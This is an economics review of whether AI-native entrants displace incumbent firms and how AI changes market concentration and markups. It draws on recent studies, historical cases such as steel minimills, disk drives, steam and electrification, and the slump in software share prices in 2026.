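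Use inside large companies is growing quickly from this low base. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at organisations that were already customers at the start. Among listed American companies, customers were larger and more valuable than other firms and spent more on research. OpenAI funded the work. The data cover only one product, so some firms in the comparison group may use a competitor's. Still, the finding fits the Census figures and suggests that the largest incumbents are not ignoring AI.

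### Early losses at older firms

Adopting AI can make a firm less productive before it makes it more productive, a pattern economists call a J-curve. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied it in American manufacturing with data they collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Their productivity and profits fell in the short run, but longer-term gains followed. The losses were concentrated in older businesses and were milder in firms with a growth strategy.

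This partly supports Henderson and Clark's argument that established routines make a new method hard to adopt. But the data predate ChatGPT and come from factories, where a failed change can stop a production line. A law firm trying contract-review software can more easily go back to its old method. Yu and colleagues find a similar dip in profit margins among S&P 500 companies as they move towards deep use of AI, but no difference in revenue per employee. They do not treat the pattern as causal.

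The running example shows how a dip might affect an incumbent already facing a cheaper rival. Suppose reorganising raises its unit cost from 60 to 65 for a year and then lowers it to 50. During that year the incumbent sells about 6.7 units and earns 44 before fixed costs, compared with 100 if it had kept the old method. From the next year it earns 278. It therefore loses 56 in the first year and gains 178 in each later year, so the change is worthwhile unless there are other large costs. But a firm without cash or patient lenders may not survive the first year.

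Barrero and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms, and McElheran and colleagues find that younger firms have smaller early losses. The Census figures, however, show more use at large firms. Many incumbents are both old and large, so they may adopt AI sooner than a small competitor of the same age but take longer than an entrant to benefit from it.

### Whether entrants take sales from incumbents

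None of this shows that incumbents are losing customers to AI-based entrants. The start-ups in the experiment won more paying customers, and the exposed start-ups in Gupta and colleagues' sample sold more, but the buyers may have been new to the market or come from other start-ups.

The closest evidence in the study by Bena and colleagues is on jobs. In exposed industries, employment at firms more than a year old rose by 3.4 per cent relative to other industries after 2022, which is not statistically different from zero. The margin of error makes a relative fall of more than about 1 per cent unlikely, so entrants had probably not caused heavy job losses at older firms by the end of 2024. This offers incumbents only limited reassurance, because job cuts can lag behind lost sales and the older firms include start-ups in their third year. Bena and colleagues attribute the lack of change to incumbents'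 slow adoption of AI.

Evidence on the survival of entrants is also thin. The AI-native start-ups in Kim and Koning's sample have smaller teams than their peers for at least three years after leaving Y Combinator, but team size doesn't show how many fail. "One-shot" launches on Product Hunt, which Kim and colleagues define as those with no update within twelve months, became more common after ChatGPT's release. This measures abandoned products, many of which probably never had a company behind them.

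Investors' behaviour suggests that more failures may follow. Gupta and colleagues find that venture capital firms with more exposure to AI made 7 per cent more investments after ChatGPT's release, and their initial investments were 12 per cent smaller. They cite earlier research which found that when Amazon's cloud service also made start-ups cheaper to found, investors backed more of them but long-term performance weakened. Gupta and colleagues expect better results from AI because it lowers labour costs throughout a firm's life, not only at the start. The start-ups founded since 2023 are too young to show whether they are right.

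Exits by incumbents will take longer to appear in the data because official statistics are published with a delay. Sales figures can show a loss of customers much sooner, either in measures of concentration across many industries or in the quarterly accounts of listed software companies, which sell the kind of product that AI-based entrants can most easily copy.

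## Will AI make markets more or less concentrated?

The start-ups that AI has encouraged will lower concentration only if they survive and grow. The number of firms a market can support depends largely on fixed costs, which AI can raise or lower.

### How fixed costs limit the number of firms

Suppose that any number of identical firms can enter the market in the running example. The price is P = a − Q, each firm has unit cost c, and each also pays a fixed cost F in every period. When N firms compete in quantities, each sells (a − c) / (N + 1) units and earns the square of that number before fixed costs. Firms enter as long as these earnings cover F, so entry stops when

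N + 1 = (a − c) / √F

Suppose a is 100 and c is 60. A fixed cost of 100 then leaves room for three firms. If AI cuts the fixed cost to 25, there is room for seven, the HHI falls from about 3,333 to about 1,429, and the price falls from 70 to 65. Markets should move in this direction if AI reduces the size a firm needs to be efficient, as the OECD (2025) argues.

AI can also lower unit costs while raising fixed costs, since a firm has to pay to redesign its work before it saves anything. If the unit cost falls to 50 and the fixed cost rises from 100 to about 278, the market has room for only two firms. The HHI rises from 3,333 to 5,000 and each firm's markup rises from about 1.17 to 1.33, but the price falls from 70 to about 66.7. A rise in concentration or markups therefore does not prove that AI has harmed customers.

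### Competition through spending on quality

The formula takes the fixed cost as given, but firms choose how much to spend on research and advertising. Most of this spending is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms' choice of how much to spend can stop concentration from falling as a market grows.

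If the market in the example grows until four times as many units sell at any price, and the fixed cost stays at 100, the number of firms rises from three to seven, just as it would if the fixed cost fell to a quarter. But a better product is now worth more to its maker, because it can win more customers and costs no more to develop. If every firm raises its fixed spending from 100 to 400 to keep up with the others, the market again has room for only three firms.

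Sutton's result predicts a minimum level of concentration, not the exact level. It also holds only if many customers will switch to a better product. Where they want different things, or buy from whoever is nearby, a firm gains little by outspending its rivals. Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. He found that large markets could be much less concentrated than small ones for products that firms hardly advertise, such as salt and sugar, but not for heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereals.

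Payroll and routine bookkeeping look more like the free-entry case. Once software gets nearly all payslips right, clients have little reason to pay for further improvement. Fraud detection, drug discovery and self-driving taxis look more like Sutton's case, because small gains in accuracy are valuable and a firm can spend enormous sums pursuing them. The OECD's policy brief on AI markets also warns that network effects and high switching costs could lead to one firm dominating some AI applications. A start-up in such a market might be cheap to found but have little chance of growing.

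The same brief describes high fixed and sunk costs in foundation models. The number of model developers has grown rapidly, but this is consistent with Sutton's theory, because a few leaders can hold most of the sales while dozens of small firms share the rest.

### Why many entrants can leave few survivors

Concentration also changes over an industry's life. In *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald modelled an industry that begins with a basic invention, which many small firms enter to use. Later, a refinement makes large-scale production cheaper, but some firms master the refinement sooner than others, partly by luck. Those firms expand, and their extra output pushes down the price. The others leave when the price no longer covers their costs. Economists call this wave of exits a shakeout, and it can happen while the industry's total sales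 are still growing. Jovanovic and MacDonald fitted their model to the American tyre industry.

The seven-firm market illustrates this. Each firm has a unit cost of 60 and a fixed cost of 25. Suppose two of them learn to produce at 50. If all seven stay, the price falls from 65 to 62.5 and the other five earn only about 6 each before fixed costs. Four of them have to leave before the fifth can cover its costs. By then the price is back at 65, the two lower-cost firms have about 43 per cent of sales each, and the HHI has risen from 1,429 to about 3,878. Customers therefore gain only while the higher-cost firms are losing money. Customers do better in Jovanovic and MacDonald's industry, because every firm is too small to affect the price and the price keeps falling as more firms succeed.

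A shakeout occurs only if some firms fail to master a refinement. Few firms will fall behind if the refinement is a better AI model that everyone can rent on the day of its release, but many could if it is a better way of organising work around AI. In the experiment with 515 start-ups, the top tenth of firms gained the most revenue from learning how others used AI, which suggests that this kind of knowledge is hard to apply. Low concentration in the first years of an AI market is therefore weak evidence that concentration will stay low.

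### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models firms of different sizes that face a fixed cost of adopting AI. It predicts that concentration will rise while few firms use AI and fall once many do.

Each firm in the model makes its own version of a product. Some firms are more productive than others, and these are larger. Customers of large firms respond less to price:

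price sensitivity = 7.21 × (relative output)^(−0.24)

Price sensitivity here is the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. The markup, meaning the ratio of price to marginal cost, equals price sensitivity divided by one less than price sensitivity. A firm with a relative output of 1, which is roughly average, charges about 16 per cent more than its marginal cost. A firm four times as large charges about 24 per cent more.

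Without AI, a firm produces with ordinary labour alone. To use AI, it first pays a fixed cost for such things as retraining staff and reorganising production. It then buys AI and hires people with AI skills, who replace some of its other workers. A firm adopts if

profit with AI − adoption cost > profit without AI

Only firms above a certain level of productivity pass this test, so the first firms to use AI are large. They buy it from developers, which produce it using data and energy. New developers can enter the AI market freely.

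Cheaper AI affects concentration in two ways. Firms that already use AI have lower costs, so they expand and take sales from other firms, which Firooz and colleagues call the AI-usage channel. Some smaller firms also decide AI is now worth its fixed cost, and they win sales back from the leaders, which is the AI-adoption channel. While AI is expensive, few firms are close to adopting it and the usage channel is stronger. As the price falls further, the adoption channel becomes stronger. The largest tenth of firms gain market share until about 15 per cent of all firms use AI, after which their share falls.

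A fall in the adoption cost produces a similar hump for a different reason. Existing users have already paid this cost, so their behaviour hardly changes. The first new adopters are among the largest tenth of firms, so their growth raises that group's share. Later adopters are smaller, and their growth reduces it. The hump remains even when firms can improve their AI with their own data, which gives large firms a further advantage.

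When AI itself gets cheaper, firms that use it keep part of the saving, so the average markup continues to rise no matter how widely AI spreads. When the cost of adopting it falls instead, the average markup rises at first, then declines as smaller firms with lower markups gain sales.

Firooz and colleagues also calculate that a subsidy of about 3 per cent of AI users' revenue would increase welfare the most, by the equivalent of about 0.35 per cent of consumption. Firms with market power produce too little, so paying large AI users to expand raises productivity. The subsidy would lower concentration but raise the average markup.

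Firooz and colleagues' forecast that concentration will now fall depends on a narrow margin. They calibrated their model to match an American adoption rate of 18 per cent, but it gives 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the peak of the hump. Some surveys find much higher rates, such as the four-country survey in which 69 per cent of executives said their firms used AI. Matching the model to that figure could also move the peak.

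The adoption rate at which concentration peaks probably also depends on how concentration is measured. When new adopters come from outside the largest tenth of firms, their growth reduces that group's share almost by definition. Firooz and colleagues find that the share of the largest 1 per cent also rises and then falls, but it may peak at a different adoption rate. To set how easily AI replaces labour, they use the price of graphics processors, which they estimate fell about 43-fold between 2010 and 2025, partly by extrapolating an earlier trend. The price a payroll company pays to subscribe to an AI service may have changed quite differently.

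The model is least useful for studying displacement. It assumes a fixed number of firms that might use AI, so no start-up enters and no incumbent closes. The "entry" that reduces concentration consists of existing small firms adopting AI. The model also compares settled states of the economy and omits the years in between, when a firm might run out of money.

### AI hiring before and after 2019

Firooz and colleagues also looked for a change in the relationship in American data. They measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills, which rose from 0.48 per cent in 2010 to 2.56 per cent in 2025. They then compared industries where this share rose a lot with those where it rose little. The table shows the extra change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share. The data cover listed companies in industries with at least five of them.

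| Extra change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

The later estimates for concentration are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the HHI, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. The link between AI and concentration has clearly weakened, but these estimates do not show that AI has begun to reduce concentration.

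The claim that markups rose with AI in both periods is less secure. The estimate for 2010–2018 is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it does not hold when Firooz and colleagues include industries with fewer than five listed firms. The later estimate still holds when those industries are included. Their markup measure compares sales with the cost of goods sold, which usually leaves out research spending. A company that hires AI researchers and spends less on production can therefore show a higher markup without earning more profit.

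Job advertisements also became a worse guide to AI use over the period. In 2012, a retailer that wanted AI to forecast demand often had to hire people to build it. By 2025, it could subscribe to a service and advertise no AI jobs. The measure therefore tends to miss the small, late adopters that reduce concentration in the model. It may also count some jobs unrelated to AI. Firooz and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest search terms for generative AI, and the list includes "transformers", which can also mean electrical equipment, and "DPO", which can stand for data protection officer.

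Data that cover only listed companies can also miss the kind of displacement that the first prediction describes. If a private start-up takes a tenth of a market from two listed incumbents in equal proportions, the incumbents' shares of listed sales do not change.

The link between AI and concentration before 2019 has better support. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used CVs to count employees with AI skills at listed American companies outside the technology sector. Companies where the share of these employees rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 saw sales grow by about a fifth more, and the effect was strongest at companies that were already large. At the industry level, the same difference was associated with a rise of 120 to 180 points in the HHI. The estimate with full controls is at the lower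 end of that range and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Babina and colleagues found a larger rise in census data for 2012 to 2017, which also covered private firms. They do not claim that AI caused the change in concentration.

The companies in Babina and colleagues' study grew by introducing new products. Those that invested more in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but their costs rose about as fast as their sales, and their sales per worker did not change. Markups did not change either. These results fit Sutton's account, in which large firms spend heavily to improve their products, better than they fit Firooz and colleagues' model, in which AI helps large firms by cutting costs. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT and mostly concerns systems that make predictions from a company's own data, where large companies had an obvious advantage.

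### Cheaper computing in China and the United States

A study of China compares AI with cloud computing. In 2013, China let foreign cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft enter with local partners, and a price war followed. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) studied how cheaper computing affected industries that relied more on cloud services or on AI. They measured this reliance by searching the business descriptions that firms had registered by 2012.

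Lu and colleagues found that industries more exposed to cloud computing gained more new firms and lost more old ones. For each standard deviation of exposure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration fell by 19 to 35 per cent, depending on the controls and on whether they calculated it from sales or assets. Exposure to AI had no clear effect on entry but raised the HHI by 10 to 19 per cent. It also made large firms 22 per cent less likely to close, medium-sized firms 5 per cent less likely to close and small firms 1 per cent more likely to close.

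Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to fixed costs. A firm that rents computing power no longer has to buy servers, while a firm that built its own AI in those years needed specialists and a lot of data. Among listed Chinese companies, those that adopted cloud computing reduced their fixed assets relative to income, and those that adopted AI increased them.

Their measure of AI is very broad, however. The search terms included "intelligence" and "automation", and many of the industries that scored high on AI but low on cloud computing were in manufacturing. Anything else that helped large Chinese manufacturers after 2013 could therefore look like an effect of AI. The source of the rise in the HHI is also unclear, since AI was associated with fewer closures and no clear change in entry or in inequality in firm size.

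In *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about computing. In their model, a firm uses computing power to learn from raw data, and a firm with too little computing power can be overwhelmed by its data. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms with a lot of data most. Data that others have already processed helps firms that lack computing power, so it reduces concentration. They test this on data from 2000 to 2023, using the launch of Amazon's cloud service in 2006 and the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

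Both findings about cloud computing could be right. Cloud services helped small firms enter in China, where an online shop could open without buying servers. They also helped established American companies gain an advantage over rivals by analysing years of customer records. If so, the effect of cheaper computing would depend on whether a market's entrants mainly lacked equipment or data.

A language model combines parts of both developments that Mihet and colleagues describe. Its developer has processed an enormous amount of text, so a new law firm with no contracts of its own can rent a model that contains a good deal of information about them. That should reduce concentration. But a large firm that connects the same model to forty years of its own contracts may gain more from it, and cheaper models would then widen its lead.

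### Building, renting and selling AI

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026), a study of company data, separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Using non-generative AI was not associated with a significant rise in market power. Sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and markups grew faster where firms patented more AI, especially in information and communications technology, where firms often sell AI as a product. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists the OECD study's data as from 2023.

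| Study | Firms and period | Measure of AI | Concentration | Markups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Listed American firms outside technology, 2010–2018 | Employees with AI skills | Higher | No change |
| Firooz and colleagues | Listed American firms, 2010–2018 | Job advertisements | Higher | Higher in the main sample only |
| Firooz and colleagues | Listed American firms, 2019–2025 | Job advertisements | No clear change | Higher |
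| Lu and colleagues | Chinese firms, 2007–2016 | Registered business descriptions | Higher | – |
| *Competition in the age of AI* | Several countries, 2023 | Use of non-generative AI | – | No significant rise in market power |
| *Competition in the age of AI* | Several countries, 2023 | AI innovation and patents | Higher | Faster growth |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies count as AI, a problem Babina raises in a survey of data on AI. Companies that hire AI specialists or patent AI are mostly building it, which takes money and data that large companies are more likely to have. Nearly all the evidence that AI raises concentration comes from companies like these or from automated factories. A bookkeeper who rents a language model is more like the Chinese firms that began renting computing power in 2013 than like either of those groups.

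This distinction cannot fully explain the results of Firooz and colleagues, who used job advertisements to measure AI use in both periods. Small firms may have begun to catch up after 2019, as the paper's model predicts. If so, concentration should soon fall in the industries where AI is spreading fastest. But job advertisements may also have stopped tracking AI use once firms could rent AI, and the later data would then be little help in judging how AI affects concentration.

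The OECD found that the link between patenting and markup growth was particularly strong in the sector that sells AI, which gives some support to the prediction that AI suppliers will take the profits. But a patent also protects its owner from imitation, so patenting firms might have raised their markups without AI.

There is little direct evidence on generative AI, the kind of AI most relevant to displacement today. *Competition in the age of AI* has only descriptive figures on firms' exposure to it, which suggest opportunities for small firms and advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities. Chatterji and colleagues think the spread of generative AI may at first reinforce existing differences between firms. More start-ups would not necessarily lower concentration, since the OECD study finds that large incumbents frequently buy them.

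## How quickly earlier technologies displaced existing firms

Generative AI is too recent to show whether incumbents reorganise in time, but several older technologies have decades of records. The pace of change varied a good deal. A new way of making steel took about forty years to reach half of American production, while makers of computer disk drives had only a few years to respond to each new product.

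### Steel

An integrated steel mill makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and turns it into steel in another furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace, so it can be efficient at a much smaller size. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used census records of individual plants to follow American mills of both types from 1963 to 2002. A plant cannot switch methods, so an established steelmaker that wanted a minimill had to build one.

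Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimated each plant's total factor productivity, the output it gets from given amounts of labour, materials and capital. After correcting for price differences, they found that minimills were about 7.5 per cent more productive. The gap was slightly larger between mills that belonged to the same firm in the same year, so differences in management do not seem to explain it.

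The productivity of the whole industry is an average weighted by market share:

industry productivity = sum over all plants of (market share × plant productivity)

This average can rise even if no plant improves. Suppose old plants have a productivity of 100 and new ones 110. If the new plants' market share grows from 10 to 50 per cent, the average rises from 101 to 105.

Steel productivity rose by 22 per cent over the period. The table divides up that growth.

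| Source of growth | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Output moved from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
| Minimills became more productive | 28% |
| Weaker integrated mills shrank or closed | 30% |
| Integrated mills that stayed open became more productive | 19% |

The 23 per cent in the first row measures direct displacement of the old technology. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) put the figure at one-third in the abstract of the published version, but the detailed breakdown supports 23 per cent.

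Integrated mills had caught up with minimills by 2002, but less than half of their gain came from improvements inside plants. The rest came mostly from the decline of the worst mills, particularly those that made steel bars. Minimills produced 24 per cent of hot-rolled bars in 1977 and 81 per cent in 2002. They struggled to make the higher-quality steel needed for sheet, and had only about 15 per cent of that market in 1997. Integrated mills that specialised in sheet were therefore much more likely to survive. This fits Christensen's account, in which entrants begin with the products that incumbents value least.

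However, some of the sales that integrated mills lost may have gone to minimills owned by the same firm. About 9 per cent of steel firms owned both types of mill, and those firms made 43 per cent of the industry's output. Workers had less protection than owners, since employment in the industry fell from about 500,000 to 100,000.

Average markups at minimills fell from 1.8 to 1.1 as more of them competed, so customers gained a lot and minimills kept less and less of the benefit of their better technology.

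### Disk drives

Disk drives changed much faster. Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, manufacturers went through five sizes, from 14 inches down to 2.5. In the working-paper version of a study of the industry, Igami (2013) found that only about half of incumbents ever made the next size, and that those that did started about two years later than entrants.

An incumbent had a reason to delay a new drive because it would take sales from its old one, which is known as the replacement effect. But if it waited, rivals might fill the market first. Its timing also depended on whether developing the new drive cost it more or less than it cost an entrant.

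Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these influences for the period when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones. Igami used data on prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, and from that estimated a firm's profit with any number of rivals. Igami then assumed that firms looked ahead and found the development costs that best explained when each firm entered, switched or left. The finished model could be used to simulate the industry's history without one of the influences.

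The working paper removes the fear of lost sales by modelling each incumbent as two independent companies, one that sells old drives and one that can develop new ones. In the published estimates, lost sales explain at least 57 per cent of the gap between incumbents and entrants. According to the working paper, the gap would have been about 59 per cent wider without incumbents' wish to enter before rivals.

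Incumbents also paid less than half as much to develop the new drive as an entrant paid to join the industry and develop it. This comparison overstates incumbents' advantage in innovation, because much of the entrant's cost came from entering the industry, and Igami thinks entrants may have been better at the innovation itself. Even so, the result weakens the case for blaming incumbents' delay on rigid organisations, as Henderson and Clark's theory would. Many incumbents could have moved earlier but had a profit motive for waiting. A software company that understands AI well might likewise launch its AI product late.

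Incumbents that switched did rather well. At most seven of them made the new drives, and four still made them in 1998. The number of entrants fell from ten to three. None of the firms that had stayed with the old size alone was left by 1998. The surviving firms still faced pressure, and Igami and Uetake (2016) describe how a dozen producers consolidated into three over about 20 years.

### Shops

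In the 1990s, when new technology was changing how American shops managed their stock, virtually all the growth in retail output per worker came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found this using records of individual shops in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*.

But a new shop may belong to an existing firm. An earlier version of the study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that much of the movement between shops took place within firms. When a chain closes a small store in town and opens a large one beside the motorway, it adds an exit and an entry to the figures but keeps its market.

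Starting a new workplace seems to have often been easier than improving an old one, and incumbents can do this too. An insurer reluctant to rebuild its claims department might open a separate subsidiary organised around AI and move customers there over several years. The disk-drive results suggest that the subsidiary should be free to take the parent's customers, because otherwise the parent still has the same reason to delay.

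### Steam and electricity

Old equipment can hold back firms founded before a better technology arrives. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) traced the move from water to steam power using census records of American flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880. Entrants were about four times as likely to use steam as water-powered incumbents were to switch to it. The share of entrants using steam rose from 29 to about 47 per cent over the period, while the share of water-powered incumbents that switched rose from 8 to about 12 per cent.

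Steam lowered the cost of producing each extra unit by about 9 per cent, but its fixed operating costs were roughly three times those of water power. Small entrants therefore kept choosing water. Some grew large enough that steam would have suited them better, but by then they had already paid for dams and waterwheels. Only 2 per cent of the mills open in 1880 had existed in 1850, so most of the mills stuck with water power were not very old. Hornbeck and colleagues call this repeated commitment to water by new mills "recurring lock-in".

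In a model of mills switching from water to steam power, the switch costs about two months' revenue, nearly all of it money already sunk in water power. In the model, steam would have reached 30 per cent of mills in 1854 if switching had been free, and in 1877 if it had been impossible.

Hornbeck and colleagues also simulated two new technologies that half of all mills would eventually use. The one with high fixed costs took 16 years to come close to that level, while the one with low fixed costs got there in its first year. They mention cloud computing and large language models as recent technologies that small firms can use without a large fixed investment.

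Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but Paul David pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors drove only about 5 per cent of American factory machinery at the end of the century. They did not reach half until around 1920. By 1930 electricity provided 80 per cent of manufacturing power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

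In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned a central shaft, and every machine had to stand where the shaft could drive it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay that draws on David's work, describes how factory owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which changed little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run each one only when needed. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that the new factories could also spread out and let in light and air. Much of this required new buildings, and David argued that it was unprofitable to replace old ones that still worked.

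David compared industries and estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The estimate does not separate old firms that rebuilt their factories from new firms that replaced them, so it does not measure how much of the effect came from displacement.

Newer research conflicts with part of this account. *Powering Up Productivity* compares industries in different counties between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and finds that output per worker rose quickly once electricity arrived. *Gains from factory electrification* finds that North Carolina factories that electrified had higher productivity and output than those that did not, and links delays in electrification to the development of transmission lines and financial markets. Factories may have waited for cheap power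 and then used it fairly well.

If electricity supply was the main obstacle, AI should raise productivity much sooner than electricity did, because offices don't have to wait for a power line. If David was right about redesign, many incumbents may now be at the stage of attaching an electric motor to the old shaft, for example by giving every claims clerk a chat assistant.

### An incumbent that kept its customers

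Mary Tripsas's *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997) covers the typesetting machine industry from 1886 to 1990. The early machines cast lines of type in hot metal. Photographic machines replaced them, followed by digital and then laser machines. Each change made much of the old engineering knowledge useless, and established firms often built worse machines than entrants did.

Mergenthaler Linotype, the leading maker of hot-metal machines, survived all of this. It owned a large library of typefaces that rivals could not easily copy, so a newspaper that wanted to keep its typefaces had a reason to wait for Linotype's version of the new machine, even if a rival's was already better. Tripsas also found that sales and service networks could protect established firms.

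Linotype's typefaces protected the company because they remained valuable after the machines changed, as Teece's argument about complementary assets would predict. The evidence is a historical case study, which does not estimate how many extra years the typefaces gave Linotype or how much they added to productivity. Clients' trust may protect an accounting firm in the same way, but a large staff trained to enter figures will not.

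Integrated steel mills had a weaker defence in sheet steel. They kept most of that market for decades because minimills could not make good enough sheet, and began to lose it once minimills could. An incumbent that relies on AI making too many mistakes could similarly lose its market as AI becomes more reliable.

### Displacement across the whole economy

Case studies probably exaggerate how common displacement is, because researchers tend to pick industries where something dramatic happened. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied nearly all private American businesses outside farming and concluded that most productivity growth between 1983 and 2013 came from incumbents. Firms' improvements to their own products contributed more than creative destruction, even when creative destruction included products that one incumbent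 took from another.

They inferred this from changes in employment. When a firm takes over a rival's product, it tends to add many jobs at once while the rival loses many. A firm that improves its own product usually grows more gradually. If creative destruction had been the main source of growth, far more firms should have had very large job gains or losses than the data show.

The method may work less well for AI. A start-up that takes a tenth of the payroll market with 15 employees adds hardly any jobs, so it could look unimportant in employment records. The incumbent's job losses would still appear, but only after it cut staff.

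Leading firms have also become harder to displace. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020), James Bessen and colleagues tracked how often one of an industry's leading firms lost its place to a rival. The rate rose from 1970 until about 2000, then fell sharply. They link much of the fall to leading firms' investment in intangible assets, especially their own software. This is a correlation, which could arise because firms that expect to keep their position invest more.

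If software did protect the leaders, it was largely because smaller rivals could not build or buy anything as good. Rivals can now rent AI that writes software, which might remove some of that protection, but it would not give them the leaders' sales records or supplier contracts. The decline since 2000 in how often leading firms lose their position is a reason to start from a low estimate, but it does not show whether AI will raise the rate.

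### What carries over to AI

AI differs from steam engines and blast furnaces in several ways that could affect how quickly firms built on it displace existing ones. Researchers have measured only some of these differences.

| Feature of AI | Likely effect on displacement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants can rent it | Faster | More new firms in industries exposed to AI |
| Incumbents can rent it too | Slower | Large firms use AI more than small ones |
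| It needs little new physical capital from its users | Faster entry, but also easier switching for incumbents | Estimates for steam, none for AI |
| It can help with its own installation | Faster change at any firm that uses it well | Measures of what AI can do, but not of how long firms take to reorganise |
| Regulators restrict some of its uses | Slower where they license firms | No estimate of the effect on displacement |
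| Clients may trust established firms more | Slower | No estimate of the effect on displacement |

A technology can spread quickly without quickly displacing existing firms. In Hornbeck and colleagues' steam model, a technology with low fixed costs spreads almost at once, partly because small entrants choose it from the start. But water-powered mills fell behind mainly because of money they had sunk in equipment, and an incumbent that rents AI has much less money sunk in this way. AI could therefore spread through an industry in a few years and leave most of the same firms in place, though those firms would not necessarily gain from it. When Hornbeck and colleagues removed switching costs from their model, so many other mills entered or switched that the original incumbents still did not gain from steam.

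The mills' switching cost was small, as applying it to the running example shows. After the cheaper entrant arrives, the incumbent sells 10 units at 70, for revenue of 700. If the period is a year, a switching cost of two months' revenue, like the mills', would be about 117. Cutting its unit cost to 50 would raise the incumbent's yearly profit by 178, so the switch would pay for itself in about eight months. If an incumbent in this position still fails to switch, it must either face a much larger cost than the mills did, probably in retraining people and changing who decides what, or be unable to change quickly at any price.

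AI may help with some of this work, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory around it. A coding agent, for example, can convert old records and rewrite the programs that use them. This could greatly shorten an insurer's two-year reorganisation if most of that time is spent on software, but it would save little time if most of it is spent arguing about which managers will lose their departments. The experiment with 515 start-ups cannot show which case is more common, because young firms have few departments to protect, and no comparable experiment exists for large incumbents.

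The size of the cost advantage also affects how quickly entrants displace incumbents. Minimills were 7.5 per cent more productive than integrated mills, and steam cut the cost of each extra unit by 9 per cent but raised fixed costs. Those modest advantages were enough to transform both industries over several decades. The entrant in the running example has unit costs a sixth lower than the incumbent's, which is roughly twice as large an advantage. Nobody has yet measured the cost advantage of real AI-native firms, but if it is that large, the steel industry's forty years would be a poor guide to how quickly they could displace incumbents.

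The disk-drive industry is probably a better guide for companies that sell software. Software products, like disk drives, last only a few years, and companies can change them without building a new factory. A cheap AI product can also take sales from an expensive one that the same company already sells. Electrification seems a closer comparison for banks and insurers, because most of the work is in reorganising what surrounds the new technology. Banks and insurers also have licences, which no disk-drive maker had.

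## What happened to software companies in 2026

If firms built on AI can displace incumbents quickly, business software should be among the first industries where it happens. Its products are code, which AI writes well, and most customers pay by subscription. Early in 2026 investors decided that displacement was coming, but by autumn many had changed their minds. At most of the companies, sales changed much less than share prices.

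### The fall and recovery in share prices

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, to sales, finance, marketing and legal tasks. This put Anthropic, a model developer, in direct competition with companies that sell office software. CNN reports that shares in Thomson Reuters fell 15.8 per cent on Tuesday 3 February, their largest one-day fall on record. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell 19.7 per cent, and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14 per cent.

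One analyst quoted by CNN feared that companies would use AI to write their own software and cancel subscriptions, in which case no rival would gain the lost sales. Another feared that AI-native firms would break into the market for legal information, which would be displacement in the usual sense.

On 24 February Anthropic announced integrations that would let its assistant work with software firms' products. The main fund that tracks American software shares rose 14 per cent between 23 February and 11 March, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), then fell again. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (2026) put the fund's loss for the year at more than 27 per cent on 9 April. An index of companies that sell software by subscription had lost almost 40 per cent. On 10 April the fund closed at its lowest since November 2023.

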